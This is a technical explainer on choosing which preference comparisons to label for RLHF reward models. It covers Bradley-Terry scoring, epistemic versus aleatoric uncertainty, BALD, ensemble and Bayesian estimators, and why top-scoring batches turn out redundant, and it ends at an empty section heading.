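# Epistemic uncertainty in reward models and why it selects redundant training examples

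## Preference labels, reward models and the two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human preferences and then use its scores to teach a language model to respond in the way people prefer. Each preference is a label on a comparison, which is one prompt with two responses. A person, or an AI judge standing in for one, labels the comparison by choosing the better response. Labels from people are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers try to pick the comparisons whose labels will teach the reward model most, a practice known as active learning. They usually pick them using the reward model's epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from having too little data and that more labels could reduce.

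### From comparisons to a trained language model

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF in three steps to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. They collected pairs of summaries and paid people to pick the better one. They fitted a reward model to those choices. Then they used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make the language model more likely to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. A penalty kept the language model close to where it started, because the reward model had seen only a narrow range of summaries and its scores became unreliable outside that range. When the team optimised too hard against an early reward model, its scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

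*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors and used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model. Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the team shuffled these comparisons into the training data as separate data points, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because the comparisons overlapped so heavily. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), places it beside imitation of example responses and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference labels are used for tasks that can't be checked this way.

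Stiennon and colleagues report that collecting preference labels took thousands of labeller hours, plus much researcher time for quality control. They released 64,832 comparisons. Extra labels bring diminishing returns, and in their tests doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. Lambert puts a smaller commercial contract for preference data at roughly $500,000. AI judges are far cheaper, and he notes that academic studies find their labels about as good for training, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. A rule for choosing which examples to label would therefore save substantial money if it reached the same accuracy with half the labels.

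### Turning choices into scores

A label records which response won. It carries no score, so the reward model needs some assumption that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the two responses have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a labeller prefers the first is

$$p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

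where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the rewards are 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $p$ is about 0.73, so the model expects 27% of labels to favour the lower-scoring response. Equal rewards give 0.5. A difference of 3 gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the labels people gave more probable. The loss for one label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that label. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks the first response and 1.31 if the labeller picks the second.

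Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 0.73, and no number of comparisons could tell the two cases apart. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make this point about pairwise data in general in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the arbitrary level by shifting all scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero. Two reward models can give very different scores and still predict the same preferences, so what matters when choosing comparisons is whether they differ on the gap between two responses.

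### Two reasons for a prediction of 0.5

A reward model may predict 0.5 for a pair of responses because people disagree about them or because it lacks relevant training data. Suppose readers are evenly split between a brief and a thorough summary of the same post. The prediction of 0.5 is then correct, and a thousand more labels would not change it. Disagreement among people that more labels would not remove is called label noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the model compares two answers to a question about tenancy law, but its training data contained no legal questions. Every labeller might choose the same answer, but the model has no basis for predicting which. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a handful of labels would change the prediction substantially. More labels are therefore worth paying for on the tenancy question but not on the summaries. However, the prediction of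 0.5 alone does not distinguish the two cases.

Preference data has a lot of label noise. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%, where chance agreement would be 50%. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% among the contractors who labelled their training data and 77.3% in a separate group. Stiennon and colleagues give 66.9% for labellers judging news summaries. The bottom of the range is somewhat doubtful, because one early figure of about 60%, from Ziegler and colleagues, describes researchers choosing among four responses, where chance agreement is 25%, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. *TaP* (2025) reports higher human agreement, near 80%, on 300 samples.

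The Bradley-Terry model can translate these percentages into approximate reward differences. If two labellers each prefer the first response with probability $p$, independently, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. If every comparison were equally hard, 60% agreement would correspond to $p \approx 0.72$ and a reward difference of about 1.0, and 75% agreement to $p \approx 0.85$ and a difference of about 1.8. Real data mix obvious choices with near-ties, so these figures are only a rough guide. They still suggest that even a perfect reward model would often have to predict a probability of around 0.7 or 0.8, and that a fair number of individual labels favour the response with the lower reward.

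Some of the noise comes from annotators who disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same comparisons again after three days and chose the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The sample is tiny, but the pattern matches the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts more reversals when the difference between responses is smaller.

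Some disagreement between people is not a mistake. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research that traces it to ambiguous wording, differing interpretations and differing values. The border between the two kinds of uncertainty is less fixed than the definitions suggest, because a reward model with information about who is labelling could predict some of the disagreement that an ordinary reward model has to treat as noise. Liu and colleagues review several such models. When a single reward model is fitted to everyone's pooled labels, as is standard, differences in values count as label noise, along with slips of attention.

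### How much one label would teach

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty requires more than one prediction per comparison. In Bayesian statistics, those predictions come from the posterior, the probability distribution over reward models given the labels seen so far. Researchers often approximate the posterior with an ensemble of several reward models, or of several output heads on one model, and use the disagreement among their predictions to measure epistemic uncertainty.

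The standard way to score that disagreement uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a label that favours the first response with probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

and the natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. Entropy peaks at $p = 0.5$, where it equals $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and falls to zero as the label becomes certain. The BALD score (for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) of a comparison is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. With $K$ ensemble members predicting $p_1, \dots, p_K$, it is

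$$\text{BALD} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} H(p_k)$$

If one ensemble member predicts 0.9 and another predicts 0.1, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. If both members predict 0.5 instead, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the score is zero. The table adds two more cases.

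| Two members' predictions | Average prediction | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.72 and 0.28 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.593 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The second row uses the probability that corresponds to 60% agreement above. The two members rank the responses in opposite orders, but one label provides only 0.10 nats of information, because labellers that noisy would often choose the response that the wrong member ranks higher.

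The BALD score is the amount by which a label is expected to reduce uncertainty about which member is right. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Shannon's theory of communication to measure how much an experiment adds to prior knowledge about a set of unknown parameters. In the first row of the table, the two members start out equally plausible, so the entropy over which of them is right is 0.693 nats. If the labeller prefers the first response, Bayes' rule gives the first member a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the entropy drops to 0.325 nats. The opposite label swaps the two probabilities, so either label removes 0.368 nats of uncertainty, which equals the BALD score.

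*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) named the score BALD and showed why it is easier to compute from predictions. Computing the drop in uncertainty about the parameters directly means updating the posterior for every candidate comparison under each possible label, while the BALD form needs only the current posterior's predictions. The paper also applied the score to preferences. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so a comparison becomes a yes-or-no classification problem.

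A simpler rule would pick the comparisons whose average prediction is nearest 0.5, keeping the first term of the score and dropping the second. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which rules of this type repeatedly select the noisiest points, and preference data contain many near-ties. Subtracting the average entropy corrects this problem if the ensemble members correctly estimate how noisy the labels are. However, the BALD score does not account for where the reward model will be used. It measures expected information about the parameters, so a comparison on a prompt unlike any that users send can score as high as one on a typical prompt.

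### Pools and batches

A selection rule, often called an acquisition function, is the procedure for choosing which comparisons to label. It often chooses from a pool, a fixed set of unlabelled comparisons. Melo and colleagues used 92,858 comparisons from the Reddit summarisation data. People had labelled all of them years earlier, so the researchers could hide the labels, reveal only those for the comparisons a selection rule chose, and measure the result against real human judgements.

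The alternative is to generate new responses to compare. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an online algorithm that samples sixteen responses to each prompt from the current language model and sends two of them for labelling. The comparisons therefore stay up to date as the language model improves. The drawback is that the evidence comes from simulated labels. Newly generated responses have no existing human labels, so the team used a larger reward model, trained on human feedback, to simulate the labeller.

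In both settings, the BALD score suits a loop that scores every candidate, labels the best one, updates the posterior and repeats. Labelling one comparison at a time is impractical for large language models. Even if retraining took only ten minutes, the 64,832 comparisons of the Reddit project would need about 450 days of retraining, and only one labeller could work at a time. Melo and colleagues rule it out for the same two reasons: labellers must work in parallel, and frequent model updates require too many resources.

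Projects therefore send comparisons out for labelling in batches and retrain the reward model between batches. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches and retraining on everything collected so far. Asghari and colleagues can use small batches of 64 prompts because their labeller is a program and their updates are incremental. Human labels bought from a vendor come more slowly. Lambert describes weekly deliveries over a typical six-week contract, so a selection rule could use earlier answers only about six times, and each time it would choose thousands of comparisons if the order is large.

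The BALD score of a comparison measures how much the reward model would learn from that comparison's label alone. When a selection rule scores each comparison separately and sends the highest-scoring ones for labeling as a batch, the batch tends to contain many near-duplicates, as Melo and colleagues found. The reward model then learns less from the labels together than the sum of their individual scores.

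## Estimating how unsure a reward model is

The BALD score compares the predictions of several reward models that all fit the labels collected so far. Ordinary training produces only one reward model, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over billions of parameters. Researchers approximate the posterior by varying some part of the model and keeping the rest fixed. The fixed part is the same in every version, so it produces no disagreement even when it is wrong. Which part they vary affects which sources of epistemic uncertainty the estimate can detect and how much compute it takes.

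### Training several complete reward models

The most direct method is to train the whole reward model several times with different random seeds. The copies should make similar predictions where the labels constrain the reward function. Elsewhere, their predictions depend partly on the random starting points, so they disagree.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to decide which comparisons to show people. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on comparisons between video clips of one to two seconds. Their ensemble had three reward models, each trained on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw with replacement from the labelled comparisons. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the comparisons on average, which adds some variety among the models. The team generated ten times as many candidate pairs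 as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most. They call this rule "a crude approximation", and in tests with simulated labels it did worse than random selection on some tasks.

Those networks were small and started from random weights. A reward model for text starts from a pretrained language model, usually the same one for every member of the ensemble. Memory and compute grow with the number of members. Five members built on a 7-billion-parameter model have 35 billion parameters in total, and each member has to process every comparison in the pool.

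Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much variety reward models lose when they share a pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about responses from a language model trained against one of them, and they disagreed most when their pretraining differed. Two reward models with different pretraining chose a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. An ensemble that shares one pretrained model therefore understates the uncertainty, but pretraining several large language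 models is too expensive for most projects.

Even the ensembles with different pretraining shared some errors. When the team trained a chat assistant against one of these ensembles, about half of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Errors that every member shares are especially hard to correct through label selection, because the members agree on the comparisons that would expose them. Those comparisons therefore get low scores and stay in the unlabeled pool.

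### Varying only part of the model

A reward model consists of a language model that turns the prompt and response into a vector of features and a small head that turns those features into a score. Melo and colleagues freeze the language model and train an ensemble of heads with a few million parameters each. The features never change, so the researchers compute them once for the whole pool and store them. This lets them use language models of up to 140 billion parameters with a single GPU.

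Heads trained on the same features and labels can end up very similar, so researchers try to keep them different. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty estimators, trains 20 heads and penalises each one for moving far from its own random starting weights. Asghari and colleagues pair each of their 100 heads with a second small network with fixed random weights. The reward includes both outputs, so training teaches the head to cancel out the random network on comparisons like those already labelled. On unfamiliar comparisons the cancellation fails, and the 100 pairs give different rewards. The additional networks increase the size of the 9-billion-parameter model by less than 5%.

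Disagreement between heads doesn't reveal problems in the features they share. If the language model gives almost identical features to a correct proof and to a copy with one sign error, every head will give the two almost the same score. The ensemble will then show almost no uncertainty about the comparison, even though it can't distinguish the two proofs.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets the features vary between ensemble members with moderate storage and compute. It leaves each large weight matrix $W$ of the language model unchanged and learns a correction $BA$, where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 16, then $W$ has about 16.8 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. An ensemble of these adapters therefore takes little storage, but running it is more demanding, because each adapter produces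 its own features and the whole language model has to process the pool once per member.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that different random starts did not make LoRA members diverse enough to give good uncertainty estimates. LoRA's design helps explain this, because training begins with $B$ set to zero, so every correction is zero and every member starts with the same features. To make the members more diverse, the team stacked their $A$ matrices and trained the members to give the stack a high nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) relative to its overall size. If two members each have a single row of length 1, this ratio is 1 when the rows are identical and about 1.41 when they are at right angles. The team used the resulting uncertainty to penalise doubtful rewards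 during reinforcement learning, not to choose which examples to label.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained model. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's activations during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one. The Monte Carlo version keeps dropout on after training, repeats each prediction with different random masks and treats the results as an ensemble. *RewardUQ* applies 20 masks just before the last layer of a language model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of a response depends on how much DPO raised its probability.

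Dropout's weakness is that the developer sets the amount of randomness in advance. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the distribution of dropout predictions unchanged, so a thousand copies of the data produce the same spread as one. The paper calls this case "somewhat contrived", since real datasets rarely consist of exact copies and new labels still change the weights. The result still matters for label selection, because a selection rule should choose a type of comparison less often as similar labels accumulate.

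### A Bayesian linear head

If the head is linear, a formula can replace the ensemble. The reward of a response with features $z$ is $r = \theta^\top z$, and the only unknown is the weight vector $\theta$. Before any labels, $\theta$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$ in every direction. Bradley-Terry labels do not lead to an exact posterior, so researchers use the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable $\theta$ and fit a Gaussian around it whose width matches the curvature of the log posterior at that point. The curvature is the matrix

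$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i} w_i\, d_i d_i^\top, \qquad d_i = z_i^+ - z_i^-, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature difference of the $i$-th labelled comparison (the preferred response's features minus the other's), and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the label. The covariance of $\theta$ is $H^{-1}$, so the variance of one response's reward is $z^\top H^{-1} z$, and the variance of the reward gap between two responses with feature difference $d$ is $d^\top H^{-1} d$.

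Each label adds information only along its own feature difference. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and people label 12 comparisons with the same feature difference, of length 1, and with predictions near 0.5. Each weight is then 0.25, so $H$ in that direction rises from 1 to 4 and the variance falls from 1 to 0.25. The variance stays at 1 in directions at right angles to it. Keeping the variance high in unlabelled directions is an advantage over ensembles, whose members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend research on estimators that explicitly represent distance from the labelled data, and the linear head does so within its feature space.

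*RewardUQ* sets every weight $w_i$ to 1. The correct weights change whenever $\theta$ does, so using them would mean recomputing the whole sum after each update. With weights of 1, each label counts at least four times as much as it should, because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 0.25. If all the predictions are near 0.5, the resulting variances are about a quarter of those the correct formula would give with a prior four times weaker, so ranking the comparisons by variance gives nearly the same order. However, the variance then depends only on which comparisons people labelled and not on how they answered.

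The method needs very little compute. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to an already trained reward model whose head has about 512 parameters, so $H$ has only about 262,000 entries. Like any method that freezes the language model, it doesn't account for uncertainty in the features. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) avoids this limitation by applying the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, but the covariance to approximate is then much larger.

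| Estimator | What varies | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete reward models | All weights, usually from one pretrained model | A full training run and a full pass over the pool for each member | Errors inherited from the shared pretrained model |
| Heads on a frozen language model | The last few layers | One pass over the pool, then cheap training | Distinctions absent from the features |
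| LoRA adapters | Small corrections throughout the model | A full pass over the pool for each member | Uncertainty on which similar members agree |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random masks in one model | One training run and repeated predictions | The effect of repeated evidence |
| Bayesian linear head | The weights of a linear head | One pass over the pool and one matrix | Distinctions absent from the features, and non-linear rewards |

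### Scoring the difference between two rewards

The uncertainty of a single response's reward, which all of these estimators can produce, is the wrong quantity for choosing comparisons. Labels determine only the difference between two rewards. Because people compare responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to every reward for that prompt leaves these differences unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues write this constant as $C(x)$, which can differ across prompts $x$ and ensemble members.

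Suppose the reward from ensemble member $k$ is the sum of an offset $c_k$, which both responses to the prompt share, and a part $s_k$ that is specific to the response. Across the ensemble, the offset has a variance of 4 and each response-specific part has an independent variance of 0.5. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_1) = \mathrm{Var}(r_2) = 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$$

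The offset accounts for most of the variance in each reward but cancels in the difference. Labels can reduce only the 1.0. Ranking comparisons by reward variance can therefore put them in the wrong order, as this two-prompt example shows.

| | Offset variance | Response variance | Reward variance | Difference variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Prompt B | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

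Prompt A has the more uncertain rewards, but a label on prompt B would usually teach the model more.

Intervals around single rewards have the same problem. For its ensemble of heads, *RewardUQ* builds an interval of two standard deviations on each side of each reward, then finds the largest plausible gap by subtracting the bottom of one interval from the top of the other. If the two average rewards on prompt A are equal, the gap can be as large as 8.5 in either direction, so the preference probability can be anywhere from 0.0002 to 0.9998. Using two standard deviations of the difference between the rewards instead narrows that range to 0.12 to 0.88.

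With a linear head, more labels cannot reduce the reward variance that comes from prompt features, because these features cancel in every $d_i$ and so no label adds to $H$ in their direction. Suppose the first feature describes only the prompt and is 2 for both responses, while the second is 1 for the first response and 0 for the other. The feature difference is then $(0, 1)$. With $\lambda = 1$ and no labels, the reward of the first response has a variance of 5 and the difference in rewards has a variance of 1. After 100 labels with this feature difference and predictions near 0.5, the variance of the difference falls to 0.04, but the variance of the first response's reward is still 4.04.

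Christiano and colleagues faced a milder form of the problem. They compared clips from anywhere in the same game or robotics task, so each reward model had only one arbitrary level, which they removed by normalising the rewards. A reward model for text has a separate arbitrary level for each prompt.

*RewardUQ* counters the offset with a centring term borrowed from Eisenstein and colleagues. For each ensemble member, it adds to the training loss

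$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \left(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\right)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $\gamma$ is a small weight. Rewards of 102 and 101 have a sum of 203 and incur a large penalty. Shifting them to 0.5 and −0.5 removes the penalty and keeps the difference at 1. If every member centres its rewards in this way, most of the disagreement about the offset disappears.

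*RewardUQ* describes the term as crucial and often overlooked, although its search for the best settings selected $\gamma = 0$ for the ensemble of heads on three of ten starting models. The term covers only the labelled comparisons, which limits its use for label selection because the members may still drift apart on unfamiliar prompts in the pool. Developers could extend it to unlabelled comparisons, since it does not depend on which response won. It is simpler to score the reward difference or the choice probability, because the offset cancels exactly in both.

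The BALD score already uses choice probabilities. Asghari and colleagues use the variance of the choice probability across their heads, which is closely related. When the members' predictions are close together, with an average of $\bar p$,

$$\text{BALD} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

For predictions of 0.72 and 0.28, the variance is 0.048, and the approximate BALD score is 0.097 nats, compared with an exact score of 0.100. Variance and the BALD score rank comparisons similarly when the average predictions are near 0.5. At an average of 0.9, the same variance gives a BALD score nearly three times as high, because the labels there are less noisy.

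*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses a cruder measure, scoring each comparison as $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of members that rank the first response higher. This also cancels the offset, but it ignores the size of the disagreement, so predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 get the same score as 0.9 and 0.1. With three members, the score can only be 0 or 0.22, so all contested comparisons tie. Small ensembles are even less adequate when a rule has to score a whole batch together.

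### An early negative result

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested whether an ensemble could choose useful comparisons to label for a language reward model. Gleave and Irving made copies of a pretrained model with 417 million parameters, gave each copy a new random final layer and fine-tuned all of its weights. Each copy trained on a random half of the labelled comparisons. The comparisons came from the same Reddit summarisation data that Melo and colleagues later used. To choose each of the 4,096 comparisons to label, the algorithm drew 16 at random and kept the one that scored highest.

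None of the rules they tried for choosing comparisons did significantly better than random selection over five training runs. One rule picked the comparison with the highest variance in choice probability across the ensemble. Another used Thompson sampling, which selects an ensemble member at random and follows its predictions. A third picked the comparison with the prediction closest to 0.5, but they suspected this rule favoured comparisons with noisy labels.

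The failure could have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor selection rule, or a pool in which all comparisons were about equally informative. To check the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full human dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from those probabilities, so they knew the exact label noise and could measure the error on every comparison. The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was about 0.25 with three members. It reached only 0.36 with 42 members, a correlation that explains about 13% of the variation. Training the members on different halves of the data made no significant difference.

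These weak correlations may not fully explain why there was no gain. If uncertainty and error were both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the most uncertain of 16 random comparisons had an error about 0.65 standard deviations above average. With a perfect estimate of error, the figure would be 1.77. The rule should still have found comparisons that the model predicted worse than usual, unless its ensemble was much less accurate than the best one in the correlation test. Other explanations are therefore possible, including Melo and colleagues' view that such rules choose redundant comparisons.

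Gleave and Irving's explanation is that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. In their view, staying close to that model lets each member be fine-tuned with few labels but also keeps the members alike. They suggested pretraining several smaller models, or using methods that imitate ensembles with thousands of members. Later findings by Eisenstein and colleagues and by Zhai and colleagues support the claim that members with a shared origin lack diversity, but neither team tested whether a more diverse ensemble would have chosen better labels. Asghari and colleagues did get useful estimates from 100 heads on one shared language model, although their labels came from a simulator and their random networks add variety by design.

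The experiment used a single summarisation task and models that are tiny by current standards. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random selection may be unusually hard to beat on such a narrow task. The results are evidence that a standard fine-tuned ensemble can give poor uncertainty estimates, but much weaker evidence about what selection can achieve with current models.

### A comparison of current estimators

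*RewardUQ* compares four estimators under the same conditions: 20 heads on a frozen language model, eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with DPO, and the Bayesian linear head. It trains them on three preference datasets, UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000), and tests them on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that the Skywork project had tuned for reward modelling. LoRA and dropout needed more computation, so the paper tests them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

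The main measure rewards an estimator for being confident when it is right and penalises it for being confident when it is wrong. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals around the two rewards do not overlap. With $T$ correct and $F$ incorrect predictions, of which $CT$ and $CF$ are confident, the score is

$$\frac{CT}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{CF}{F + 0.2T}$$

For example, an estimator might get 80 of 100 comparisons right and be confident about 40 of those and 4 of its 20 mistakes. Its score would be $40/84 - 4/36$, or about 0.37. The test uses intervals around single rewards, so any remaining disagreement about the offset makes an estimator look less confident about preferences than it is.

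The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. All four estimators were reasonably well calibrated, meaning their predicted probabilities roughly matched how often people preferred each response. The score improved less with each increase in model size, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

The starting model mattered more than the estimator. Both methods that freeze the language model improved substantially when they started from a Skywork model, which is already tuned on preferences. When they started from a general-purpose Qwen3 model, they did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the features during training. This fits the weakness of frozen features described above, since a preference-tuned model is more likely to represent the distinctions people care about. According to *RewardUQ*, most earlier work started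 from general-purpose models and could have had better estimates.

The drawback of that advice is that the Skywork models had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs, roughly 400 times as many as Stiennon and colleagues released. A project that starts from one of these models probably has less left to learn about ordinary preferences, so careful label selection may help mainly in specialised areas that those pairs cover poorly.

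*RewardUQ* did not use any of the estimators to select labels, and its ranking of them may not carry over to that task. Its score depends on the width of the intervals, whereas a selection rule depends mainly on how an estimator ranks the comparisons. Multiplying all of an estimator's variances by ten would make its intervals overlap far more often and could sharply lower its score, but a rule that ranks comparisons by the variance of the reward difference would still choose the same ones.

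## Why the highest-scoring comparisons repeat one another

A selection rule that fills a batch with the highest-scoring comparisons computes every score from the same posterior, before any of the new labels arrive. Labelling one comparison would change the scores of the others, and those of similar comparisons would fall the most. Similar comparisons also start with similar scores, so the batch often contains several that would lose much of their value once one of them was labelled.

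### How one label lowers the other scores

Let $S = H^{-1}$ be the posterior covariance of the head's weights, where $H$ is the matrix from the Laplace approximation. For a comparison with feature difference $d$, the gap between the two rewards has variance $d^\top S d$. Labelling the comparison adds one term to $H$, namely $w\,dd^\top$ with $w = p(1-p)$. The Sherman-Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting a matrix after an addition of this form, gives the new covariance:

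$$S_{\text{new}} = S - \frac{w\, S d\, d^\top S}{1 + w\, d^\top S d}$$

Now take any other comparison in the pool, with feature difference $u$. Multiplying by $u$ on both sides gives the new variance of its reward gap:

$$u^\top S_{\text{new}}\, u = u^\top S u - \frac{w\,(u^\top S d)^2}{1 + w\, d^\top S d}$$

The last term is the drop. It depends on $u^\top S d$, the posterior covariance of the two reward gaps, which is large when the plausible reward models with a bigger gap on one comparison also have a bigger gap on the other. Dividing this covariance by the two standard deviations gives a correlation $\rho$. With $v = d^\top S d$, the drop as a fraction of the old variance is then

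$$\rho^2 \cdot \frac{w v}{1 + w v}$$

Suppose both comparisons have a variance of 4 and the reward model predicts 0.5 for the first, so that $w = 0.25$ and $wv = 1$. The second factor is then one half. If the second comparison is a copy of the first, its variance falls from 4 to 2. At a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 2.38, at 0.5 it falls to 3.5, and at zero it stays at 4. Because the correlation is squared, a copy with its two responses swapped loses as much variance as an ordinary copy.

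*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) uses a closely related update. Zhou and Biyik treat preference learning as a tracking problem and revise the covariance after every label with an extended Kalman filter, a method from robotics and signal processing. They also note that $w$ approaches zero as the prediction becomes confident, so labeling a pair the reward model already predicts well has very little effect on other pairs.

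Which response wins affects the average rewards but not the drop in variance, so a selection rule could calculate that drop before anyone has labelled anything. Ranking comparisons by their separate scores doesn't use this information.

The formula is exact for a linear head with a Gaussian posterior and a fixed $w$. The 512-parameter head in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* is close to this case. If the reward model's features also change during training, the formula is a local approximation. Liu and colleagues caution that researchers have not fully studied how good such approximations are for deep networks.

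### Ten copies against ten unrelated comparisons

Under the same Gaussian approximation, a label on a comparison with variance $v$ provides $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1+wv)$ nats of information about the head's weights. For a batch, put the feature differences in the rows of a matrix $D$. If every comparison has the same $w$, the labels together provide

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\det\!\left(I + w\,D S D^\top\right)$$

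When the reward gaps are uncorrelated, the matrix is diagonal and the formula reduces to the sum of the separate scores. Correlation always makes the determinant smaller than the product of the diagonal entries, so the sum can overestimate how much the reward model will learn from a batch but can't underestimate it.

A pool might contain ten copies of one comparison, each with a variance of 4, and ten unrelated comparisons, each with a variance of 3. If the reward model predicts 0.5 for all of them, each copy scores $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 = 0.347$ nats and each unrelated comparison scores $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.75 = 0.280$ nats. A rule that takes the ten highest scores therefore picks the ten copies.

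| Batch | Sum of separate scores | Information from the labels together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies, variance 4 | 3.47 nats | $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 11 = 1.20$ nats |
| Ten unrelated comparisons, variance 3 | 2.80 nats | 2.80 nats |

The ranking selects the batch that provides less than half as much information. This mistake can happen even when the variances aren't close, because ten unrelated comparisons with a variance of only 1.1 would still provide slightly more information than the ten copies. The best ten from this pool are one copy and nine unrelated comparisons, which together provide 2.86 nats.

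Exact copies are an extreme case. In the next table, the ten variances stay at 4 while the correlation between every pair of reward gaps changes.

| Correlation between reward gaps | Sum of separate scores | Information from the labels together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 3.47 | 1.59 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | 2.76 |
| 0 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the batch loses only a fifth of its apparent value and is about as good as the unrelated batch. Most of the loss comes from comparisons that are nearly interchangeable.

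The Gaussian approximation overestimates the information from both batches because it holds $w$ at 0.25, although $w$ is smaller for the plausible reward models that predict a large gap. Computing the entropies exactly for normally distributed gaps lowers the two scores to about 0.23 and 0.20 nats. The copies still rank higher, with a total score of 2.3 nats against 2.0, but together they still provide less than 1 nat.

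### Double counting without the approximation

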